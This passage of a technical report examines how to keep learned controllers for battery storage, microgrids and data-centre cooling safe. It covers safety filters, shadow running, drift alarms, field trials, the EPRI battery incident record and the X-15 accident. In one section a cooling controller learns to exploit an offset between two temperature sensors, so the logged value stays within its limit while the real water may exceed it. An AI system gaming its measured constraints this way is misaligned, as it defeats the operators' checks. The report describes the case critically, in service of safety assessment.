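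This calculation also requires the filter and the trip to be independent, so the trip should measure each cell's voltage directly instead of using the management system's charge estimate. Ideally, the filter would also have its own current sensor, since otherwise an error in the shared estimate would affect the learned controller and the filter at the same time.

A safety filter can enforce only the limits it is given. For example, a filter that limits only charge will not stop a cell from overheating at 60 per cent charge. Hess and colleagues stress that identifying the hazards and defining the operating conditions remain separate tasks.

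### Plants that need power to stay safe

A filter also needs a safe state to which it can bring the plant. In *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering*, one of the simulated robots is a car, and the proof relies on the car always being able to stop. For a battery connected to a strong public grid, the equivalent is usually zero power. Zero power protects against overcharging and stops the heating from the current, but it does not stop a cell that has already begun to burn.

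In an isolated microgrid, zero battery power may be dangerous. If solar panels produce 500 kW more than the load uses while the battery is at 89.5 per cent charge, the filter caps charging at 316 kW, leaving a surplus of 184 kW. The grid's frequency then rises until something reduces the solar output or disconnects the panels. The filter enforces the charging limit but shifts the hazard from the battery to the grid. A better design would also limit the solar inverters in the same step.

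Filters for isolated grids therefore have to treat frequency as a safety limit too. *Decentralized Control Barrier Function Filters for Frequency Containment With Inverters* (2026) studies filters that run separately on each inverter and adjust its output to contain the frequency. Each inverter has only estimates, so the paper bounds how far the grid's behaviour can differ from its behaviour under an ideal filter, provided the estimation errors stay within known limits.

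The conflict is harder to resolve when a hospital is running on its battery during a power cut. If a cell reaches 60 °C, the trip protects the battery and anyone near it, but it also cuts the supply to the wards. No filter setting can then both protect the battery and keep the wards supplied. The designer has to prevent the cells from getting that hot, for example by disconnecting the laundry and some of the air conditioning at 50 °C, or by starting a generator early.

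The battery reserve also depends on how reliably the generator starts. To allow a second attempt after a failed start, the battery must carry the 300 kW load for ten minutes instead of five, which raises the reserve from 2.6 to 5.3 per cent. Even then, the plan ends in a safe state only if one of the two attempts succeeds, so the safety argument must include the generator's reliability. The microgrid in the Simplex experiment avoided this difficulty because its backup controller kept supplying power.

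### Limiting how far the controller can change

Besides using a filter to restrict individual commands, operators can restrict how the controller changes between releases, which makes the demands on the filter and the protection system more predictable.

The most direct way to update a learning-based controller is to release frozen versions and keep the previous one ready for reinstallation. An operator with 500 batteries might first install a new version in 10 of them for a week. This would expose a gross fault, such as a reversed sign in the power command. But a fault that occurs on average once a year in each battery would have only an 18 per cent chance of appearing during the trial, so a week without faults is a weak reason to update the other 490.

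A new version can also run in shadow, where it receives live data and calculates commands while the old version still controls the battery. In a week, the fleet would produce about five million pairs of commands, and the operator could count how many of the new version's commands the filter would have changed. The shadow program cannot endanger the plant as long as it cannot send commands to the inverter.

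Like a test on recorded temperatures, shadow running does not show the effects of the new version's own commands. Suppose the new version would discharge hard during two price spikes on a hot afternoon and recharge in between, while the old version discharges only during the second. The shadow version receives measurements from cells that have rested, so its command at the second spike looks harmless. If it had been in control, the cells would already have been warm from the first discharge and recharge. The operator can reduce this gap by letting the shadow version control a simulated battery under the same weather and prices, but the results then depend on the simulator.

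Damare and colleagues used shadow running to train their network, not to decide whether to accept it. While the backup controlled the microgrid, the network proposed commands, and a simulation calculated the effect each would have had one step ahead. Training the network on the backup's commands instead worked about as well and needed no model, so they preferred it.

When a controller keeps learning in service, bounded adaptation confines each parameter to a range that engineers have tested or proved safe. The resistance estimate *R*, for example, is limited to 20 to 40 milliohms. If *R* stays at the upper limit for several days, either the battery has aged more than the design allows for or a sensor is wrong, and an engineer should find out which.

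A network's weights have no such physical meaning, so it may be easier to bound its commands. The operator could keep a frozen network as a reference and let the learning version depart from it by at most 50 kW. But after six hours of charging at 50 kW above the reference, the battery's state of charge would be 28.5 percentage points higher than under the reference. The bound therefore has to cover accumulated energy as well as power.

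Drift alarms watch for changes that these limits don't prevent. One simple alarm compares each day's peak cell temperature with a model's prediction. If *e* is the amount by which the measured peak exceeds the prediction, the alarm keeps a running total:

*S*(new) = max(0, *S* + *e* − 0.5 °C)

Suppose the alarm sounds when *S* reaches 5 °C. A failed fan that raises the peak by 6 °C triggers it on the first day. Ageing that adds a steady 1 °C triggers it after ten days, and a constant excess of 0.4 °C never does. A lower threshold would detect ageing sooner but cause more false alarms. Even one false alarm per battery per year would mean more than one a day across the fleet, and staff may start to ignore them.

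The filter can hide drift from operators. Hess and colleagues note that filters only block commands that would take the system outside the safe set and do not detect changes in the data. A battery whose controller has deteriorated may therefore stay below 90 per cent charge for months and look healthy in the log. The number of interventions is a better indicator, because a rise from two a day to forty means that the controller, the battery or the market has changed.

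The right response depends on the cause. If learning in service has made the controller worse, the operator can stop the learning and reinstall the last release. If the battery has aged, reinstalling the last release won't help, because that release was trained for the battery's earlier condition. Lowering the power limit is safer in that case, at least on a grid that can do without the battery's full output.

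## Field trials and incident records

Learned controllers have run the cooling in some of Google's data centres since 2017, and researchers have since tried similar controllers in commercial buildings and homes. The main public evidence on grid batteries is a record of fires and other failures, which seldom includes the type of controller used.

### Google's data centres

DeepMind, Google's AI subsidiary, announced in 2016 that machine learning had cut the energy used to cool Google's data centres by up to 40 per cent. That system only made recommendations, and data-centre managers decided whether to act on them, according to MIT Technology Review's *Google just gave control over data center cooling to an AI* (2018). *Digital Twin-Based Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* (2026) notes that other researchers later criticised the 40 per cent claim for its lack of peer review and reproducibility.

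The next version controlled the plant directly. *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) explains that every five minutes a program in the cloud reads thousands of sensors, and neural networks predict how possible commands would affect energy use and temperature. The program discards commands in which it has low confidence and checks the rest against the operators' safety limits. The data centre's own control system checks the chosen command again before carrying it out. If the AI breaches a limit, the plant switches automatically to a neutral state, and operators can return to conventional rules at any time. Google also accepted smaller savings by confining the controller to a narrower operating range.

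Gamble and Gao report a 12 per cent improvement in energy per unit of cooling at launch and about 30 per cent nine months later. The baseline is the plants' own past performance, so the 30 per cent would include any other improvement during those months, such as cleaner heat exchangers.

Google describes the system as safe and dependable but doesn't report how many hours the controller ran or how many breaches, automatic switchovers or operator interventions occurred. Ten sites would take 3.4 years to accumulate the 300,000 failure-free hours that support SIL 1 by the plain formula, so Google may by now hold a long enough record. However, that record would cover many versions of the controller, which kept changing as its training data grew.

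### Live trials at two commercial sites

*Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) describes trials that DeepMind and Google ran with Trane, a supplier of building management systems, on two chiller plants. One plant served several university buildings, and the other a complex with shops, restaurants, flats and a clinic. Each trial lasted three months.

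The core algorithm was similar to the one in Google's data centres. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) does not count Google's system as confirmed reinforcement learning, because it may have been a form of predictive control. The distinction matters little for safety assurance, because in either case trained networks determine the commands and retraining can change those commands.

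The team retrained ten networks every day. Every five minutes, the program generated up to 100,000 combinations of settings that satisfied 59 constraints on the settings themselves. For each combination, the networks predicted, over the next 15 minutes, the plant's energy use and the values covered by 24 further constraints, such as water temperatures. The program added a margin for disagreement among the networks and discarded any combination that might breach a limit. It usually chose the remaining combination with the lowest predicted energy use, but in 5 per cent of decisions, or about 14 times a day, it experimented on the working plant with a promising combination about which the networks were uncertain.

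At two sites, the learned controller and Trane's rule-based controller ran the plant on alternate days. Luo and colleagues excluded the first two hours after each handover and compared only hours with similar outdoor temperatures and cooling loads. The learned controller used 9 per cent less energy at one site and 13 per cent less at the other. Trane had tuned its rules before the trial, which made them a fairer baseline.

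The program could guarantee that its commands stayed within their constraints, but not that measured values did, because those also depend on the weather and the building. It breached some limits on measured values, at a rate that Luo and colleagues call comparable to the rule-based controller's. Some limits were so tight that both controllers broke them, and the team revised these with Trane. Matching the old controller's breach rate is a reasonable standard for comfort, since slightly warm water only makes a building stuffy. It is little evidence of safety against a rare hazard such as water freezing inside a chiller, which the equipment's own cut-outs guard against.

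Control returned to Trane's rules automatically if the learned controller exceeded a constraint by more than a set tolerance or found no permitted command. Either company could also switch it off, and Trane had to re-enable it by hand. Luo and colleagues mention that the plant sometimes ejected the controller, but don't say how often. The building management system could also alter a command before it reached the equipment. The published breaches therefore reflect the controller and its safeguards together, and the controller's own requests may have breached the constraints more.

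### Problems that the live trials exposed

In these trials, facility managers could easily judge whether a particular situation was acceptable, but they had never had to list every constraint as a formula. Some constraints in the first lists conflicted, which sometimes left the program with no permitted command. Others ruled out commands that the rule-based controller was already using safely. The team corrected the constraints as it found these cases, so the specification was still changing while the controller ran the plant. Under IEC 61508, each correction to a safety-related controller would go through the modification procedure.

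The networks also had a fault that ordinary accuracy tests missed. Early versions predicted well, but their predictions did not depend on the commands at all. The rule-based controller had rarely varied its commands, so the plant's state was enough to predict what happened next. Such a network is useless for choosing between commands, however small its average error.

Luo and colleagues tested whether a model's predictions changed correctly when a single command changed. For example, the model should predict that running two chillers instead of one takes more power at a cooling load of about 700 kW but less at 2,800 kW. The average score over many such tests became the main criterion for releasing a new model. A battery supplier could similarly check that a thermal model predicts hotter cells when only the charging power rises.

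The controller also exploited a difference between two sensors, which seems less reassuring for safety. The main supply pipe had a temperature limit of 7.2 °C, and the sensor inside one chiller read 1.1 °C higher than the sensor in the pipe. The controller learned to set that chiller to 8.3 °C, which brought the pipe sensor to exactly 7.2 °C. Luo and colleagues present this as an improvement because warmer water takes less energy to produce, but it is harmless only if the pipe sensor is the accurate one. If that sensor read 1.1 °C low, the water was above its limit while the logged temperature was within it. A battery controller could similarly learn to exploit a cell sensor that reads low.

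### A production data centre

Zhan, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Center Cooling System Optimization Using Offline Reinforcement Learning*, tested a controller in a large commercial data centre. It sets the fan speed and water valve of each air-cooling unit, so a room with 11 units needs 22 commands. It learned from logs of past operation, without having to experiment on the live plant. Over 2,000 hours of trials, it saved 14 to 21 per cent of cooling energy without violating any safety or operating limit.

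The reward used in training discourages overheating but does not forbid it. For each temperature sensor in the aisles that supply cold air to the servers, the penalty is proportional to

ln(1 + e^(*T* − limit))

The penalty is 0.7 at the temperature limit and about 5 when the air is five degrees above it. A large enough saving could outweigh this penalty, as it could the €150 charge for hot cells. The clean record therefore covers only those 2,000 hours, and the reward does not guarantee the same result in other conditions.

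Zhan and colleagues compared their method with others on a 22-server test installation, because safety violations are unacceptable in production data centres. This was responsible, but it means the production record covers only the controller they already considered safe enough to install.

### Exposure hours and rare hazards

| Trial | Plant | Time under the learned controller | Energy saved | Breaches of limits |
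|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gamble and Gao | Several Google data centres | Not given | About 30% | Not given |
| Luo and colleagues | Two commercial sites | About 2,200 hours, estimated from alternate days | 9% and 13% | Some, at a rate comparable to the rule-based controller's |
| Zhan and colleagues | One production data centre | Up to 2,000 hours | 14–21% | None |

Trials of this length can measure energy savings well. Suppose a plant's daily energy use, corrected for weather and load, has a standard deviation of 10 per cent, and each controller runs for 45 days. If the days are independent, the standard error of the difference between the two averages is 10 × √(2/45), or 2.1 percentage points. A 9 per cent saving is more than four times that, so it is unlikely to be due to chance.

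The same 45 days provide almost no evidence about rare hazards. Even if no dangerous failure occurs in that time, the 95 per cent upper bound on the dangerous failure rate is about one every 15 days. Extending the trial to 2,000 hours without a dangerous failure lowers the bound to 1.5 × 10⁻³ an hour, which is 150 times the upper limit for SIL 1. A controller that failed dangerously four times a year would have a 40 per cent chance of running for 2,000 hours without such a failure.

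A trial's timing matters as well as its length. Luo and colleagues chose periods between the warm and cool seasons to get varied weather, and one trial paused for part of August. The controller's advantage was smallest in hot weather with high loads, when the equipment runs close to capacity and there is the least room for error.

Selective publication can make the combined record look better than it is. Suppose 20 sites each plan to run a controller for 2,000 hours, but five stop halfway after a dangerous failure and never publish. The other 15 report 30,000 hours without a dangerous failure, which gives an upper bound of 10⁻⁴ dangerous failures an hour. The full record has five failures in 35,000 hours, and that rate of 1.4 × 10⁻⁴ an hour is above the bound. Nobody knows how many trials of learned energy controllers have ended this way, but the companies and researchers who build the controllers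 write most of the reports and have little reason to publish a trial that went badly.

### Trials in homes and offices

The largest review of field trials in buildings also finds weaknesses in how researchers measure savings. *Lessons learned from field demonstrations of model predictive control and reinforcement learning* (Khabbazi, Pergantis and colleagues, 2025) examines 104 papers on heating, ventilation and air conditioning, 24 on homes and 80 on commercial buildings. Model predictive control uses a model of the building to plan several hours ahead, carries out the first step and then plans again. Many of these controllers are not learned, so the review covers a wider class of controllers than the Google trials.

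Khabbazi and colleagues judge that 71 per cent of the demonstrations used methods that may give unreliable estimates of performance. In the rest, cost savings averaged 16 per cent in homes and 13 per cent in commercial buildings, weighted by the length of each test. *Small HVAC Control Demonstrations in Larger Buildings Often Overestimate Savings* (2026) describes a further bias. This could happen, for example, when a test controls only a few rooms and neighbouring rooms, still under the old controller, supply some of the heating or cooling for those rooms.

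Khabbazi and colleagues found that only 4 per cent of 2,892 relevant papers concentrated on field trials. Only 13 of the 104 field papers reported the costs of deployment, operation and maintenance or discussed related difficulties. An assessor therefore has little information about how often staff had to intervene, restart a program or repair a sensor.

*Comparative Field Deployment of Reinforcement Learning and Model Predictive Control* (2025) reports a trial in a home, in which predictive control did better once comfort was taken into account. The researchers had trouble starting the learned controller safely and keeping its online learning sound in a live system. These difficulties are practical examples of the problems with exploration and changing versions.

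*Dual-Loop Control in DCVerse* (2026) describes the use of reinforcement learning in production-scale data centres as still at an early stage. *Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers* (2026) concludes that evidence from deployment lags behind the sophistication of the algorithms.

Published field trials of learned controllers on batteries and grids appear to be rarer still. The Brussels trial with four home installations is the closest match to the invented fleet, but it ran each controller for only about 1,150 hours. It is still more useful to an assessor than a longer trial that reports only savings, because the researchers published how far the learned controllers exceeded the grid limit.

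### Causes of battery failures

The Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), an American non-profit, keeps the most comprehensive public list of failures in grid and commercial batteries. Its *BESS Failure Incident Database* (BESS means battery energy storage system) goes back to 2011. It covers failures that increased safety risks, typically through fire or explosion, and excludes home batteries.

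EPRI (2024) worked with the battery-software company TWAICE and the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory to analyse the 81 incidents then in the database. The analysts could assign a cause to only 26 (32 per cent). Some classifications came from published investigations, and the others were expert judgements based on public details and interviews.

Faults in integration, assembly and construction were the most common cause of the battery storage incidents. Most of these faults involved wiring, cooling, fire suppression and other equipment outside the cells and controls. Operation was the second most common cause, and the analysts traced every such failure to the controls. They traced only three incidents directly to cells or modules. EC&M's *What's Causing Storage Battery Failures and Fires?* reports that all 16 classifiable incidents in the last three years of the analysis involved either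 the controls or this other equipment.

At least eight of the 26 classified incidents involved the controls: seven operating failures in South Korea in 2018 and 2019, and a fire in California in 2022. However, EPRI's controls category includes sensors, communications, the battery management system and the energy management system, as well as unsuitable operating limits. The analysis does not count failures of energy management controllers separately.

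The South Korean cases show how the number of fires attributed to control failures depends on the classification. A significant share of these fires occurred with the batteries above 90 per cent charge. EPRI counted many of them as control failures because tighter limits could have prevented them, but acknowledges that the cells may have been defective. EPRI also suspects that it finds few manufacturing faults because fires and explosions destroy the evidence. Operating data stored elsewhere can survive a fire, so investigators may find it easier to establish that the charge was too high than that a cell was faulty.

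South Korea is also one of the few places where a failure rate per installation can be estimated. It had 947 battery installations in 2018, and the database lists 27 incidents there in 2018 and 2019. Ignoring growth during those years, the rate is about 1.4 per cent of installations a year, or 14 times the 0.001 hazardous events per unit that the operator of the invented fleet tolerates. Even a rough estimate like this is impossible for learned controllers without knowing how many batteries they run.

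EPRI reports that the worldwide failure rate fell by 99 per cent between 2018 and 2025. The rate is per unit of deployed capacity, so it can fall as installations get larger, even if each one is no safer. If the average installation became ten times as large and each still failed as often as before, the rate would fall by 90 per cent. Better designs and practices probably explain much of the improvement, but the figure does not show how much.

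### The Elkhorn fire

A fire broke out on 20 September 2022 at the Elkhorn battery plant in Moss Landing, California. Tesla had built the system for the utility Pacific Gas & Electric, and the companies published the investigation. According to EPRI's summary, someone had installed a vent shield incorrectly and dislodged a valve, which left an opening in a battery container. Rainwater entered and caused electrical arcing. The cells in one unit then went into thermal runaway, in which their own heat drives reactions that produce more heat.

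The monitoring equipment began raising alarms for loss of insulation two days before anyone reported smoke and fire, but the system did not pass them on to the operator properly. EPRI concludes that proper reporting could have prevented the initial fault from growing into a fire that consumed the unit. It therefore classifies the incident as both an integration failure and a design failure of the control system.

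HSE's assumption that an operator misses one alarm in ten applies only if the alarm reaches the operator. At Elkhorn, the fault was between the detector and the operator, so a calculation that included only the detector's PFD and the operator's reliability would have missed it. Nothing in EPRI's account suggests that charging or discharging commands contributed to the fire, so a safety filter that limited charge and temperature might have worked correctly without preventing it.

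Protection may be even less complete while a plant is being built, and a PFD calculated for the finished plant does not apply while part of the protection is switched off. EPRI notes that some failures occurred during commissioning, before monitoring and communications were working. In 2021, a coolant leak during commissioning at the Victoria Big Battery in Australia led to a fire that spread across two units. Of the failures where EPRI knows the plant's age, 72 per cent happened during construction, commissioning or the first two years of operation.

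### Learned controllers in the incident record

EPRI's analysis does not identify a learned controller in any battery incident, but this is weak evidence that learned controllers are safe. Two-thirds of the incidents had no known cause, and the classification does not distinguish a trained network from fixed rules. If a learned controller had kept a battery too full for too long, the incident would be classified as an operating failure in the controls, like the South Korean cases.

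Investigators often cannot publish what they know. EPRI reports that manufacturers are reluctant to disclose causes, that legal disputes prevent the release of some investigations, and that in 2024 no US federal, state or local authority required incident reporting. Its graph of failure rates includes 33 non-public incidents that are not in the database.

The database also omits cases in which protection worked. If a controller drives a battery to 60 °C and the contactors open, no fire follows and EPRI has no incident to record. If a learned controller doubled the demand rate in the invented fleet, the expected number of hazardous events would rise from one every four years to one every two. That change could easily go unnoticed in three years of incident reports, but the operator would soon see it in the trip log. Published counts of trips, filter interventions and returns to conventional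 control, with operating hours, would therefore be much more informative than a list of fires.

### Adaptive control in flight

The best-known accident in which an adaptive controller played a part involved the third X-15 built, a rocket-powered research aircraft. Its control system adjusted its own gains, which set how far the control surfaces moved in response to a given error. The system raised each gain until a slight oscillation began, then reduced it.

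On 15 November 1967, the X-15 drifted sideways near the top of its climb and went into a spin at about five times the speed of sound. The pilot, Michael Adams, recovered from the spin, but the aircraft began to oscillate violently in pitch. As it descended into denser air, each movement of the control surfaces had a stronger effect, so the adaptive system needed to reduce its gain. It kept the gain high, and the oscillation continued. The aircraft broke up and Adams died. Adaptation was only one of several causes. An electrical disturbance had already affected the controls, and Adams had probably misread an instrument.

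The same aircraft had made 64 earlier flights without such an accident. By the plain formula, that record gives a 95 per cent upper confidence bound of about 5 per cent on the probability of such an accident per flight, which is not strong evidence of safety. The earlier flights also did not test how the gains would adjust during recovery from a spin at that speed. Similarly, the battery's resistance estimate becomes unstable only at high currents, so operation at lower currents would not reveal the problem.

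The NASA flights that Ladkin uses as his counterexample to ISO/IEC TR 5469 came later. A modified MD-11 airliner landed on engine thrust alone in 1995. According to Ladkin, a neural network turned the pilots' ordinary control inputs into thrust commands and continued to adapt in flight. The F-15 trials followed in the early 2000s. Their aims included letting the pilot fly normally after the loss of some control surfaces and enabling manoeuvres that standard controls could not achieve.

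These programmes showed that engineers could fly adaptive neural controllers under supervision, but they did not establish a failure rate for unsupervised use. Pilots were on board, and the flights were over a sparsely populated part of the Mojave Desert, where a crash was unlikely to harm anyone on the ground. Ladkin quotes NASA researchers who described their method as verification over an "exhaustive state space" by Monte Carlo simulation, which means running many randomly chosen cases. Random cases cannot exhaust a continuous range of speeds, altitudes and faults, so the flights relied on the pilot and the remote location for protection in cases the simulations had missed.

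Wilkinson and colleagues report that civil aviation safely uses expert systems to assist people, but not as the primary means of making decisions. Google's AI cooling system also began in an advisory role in 2016, and within about two years it was controlling the plants directly.
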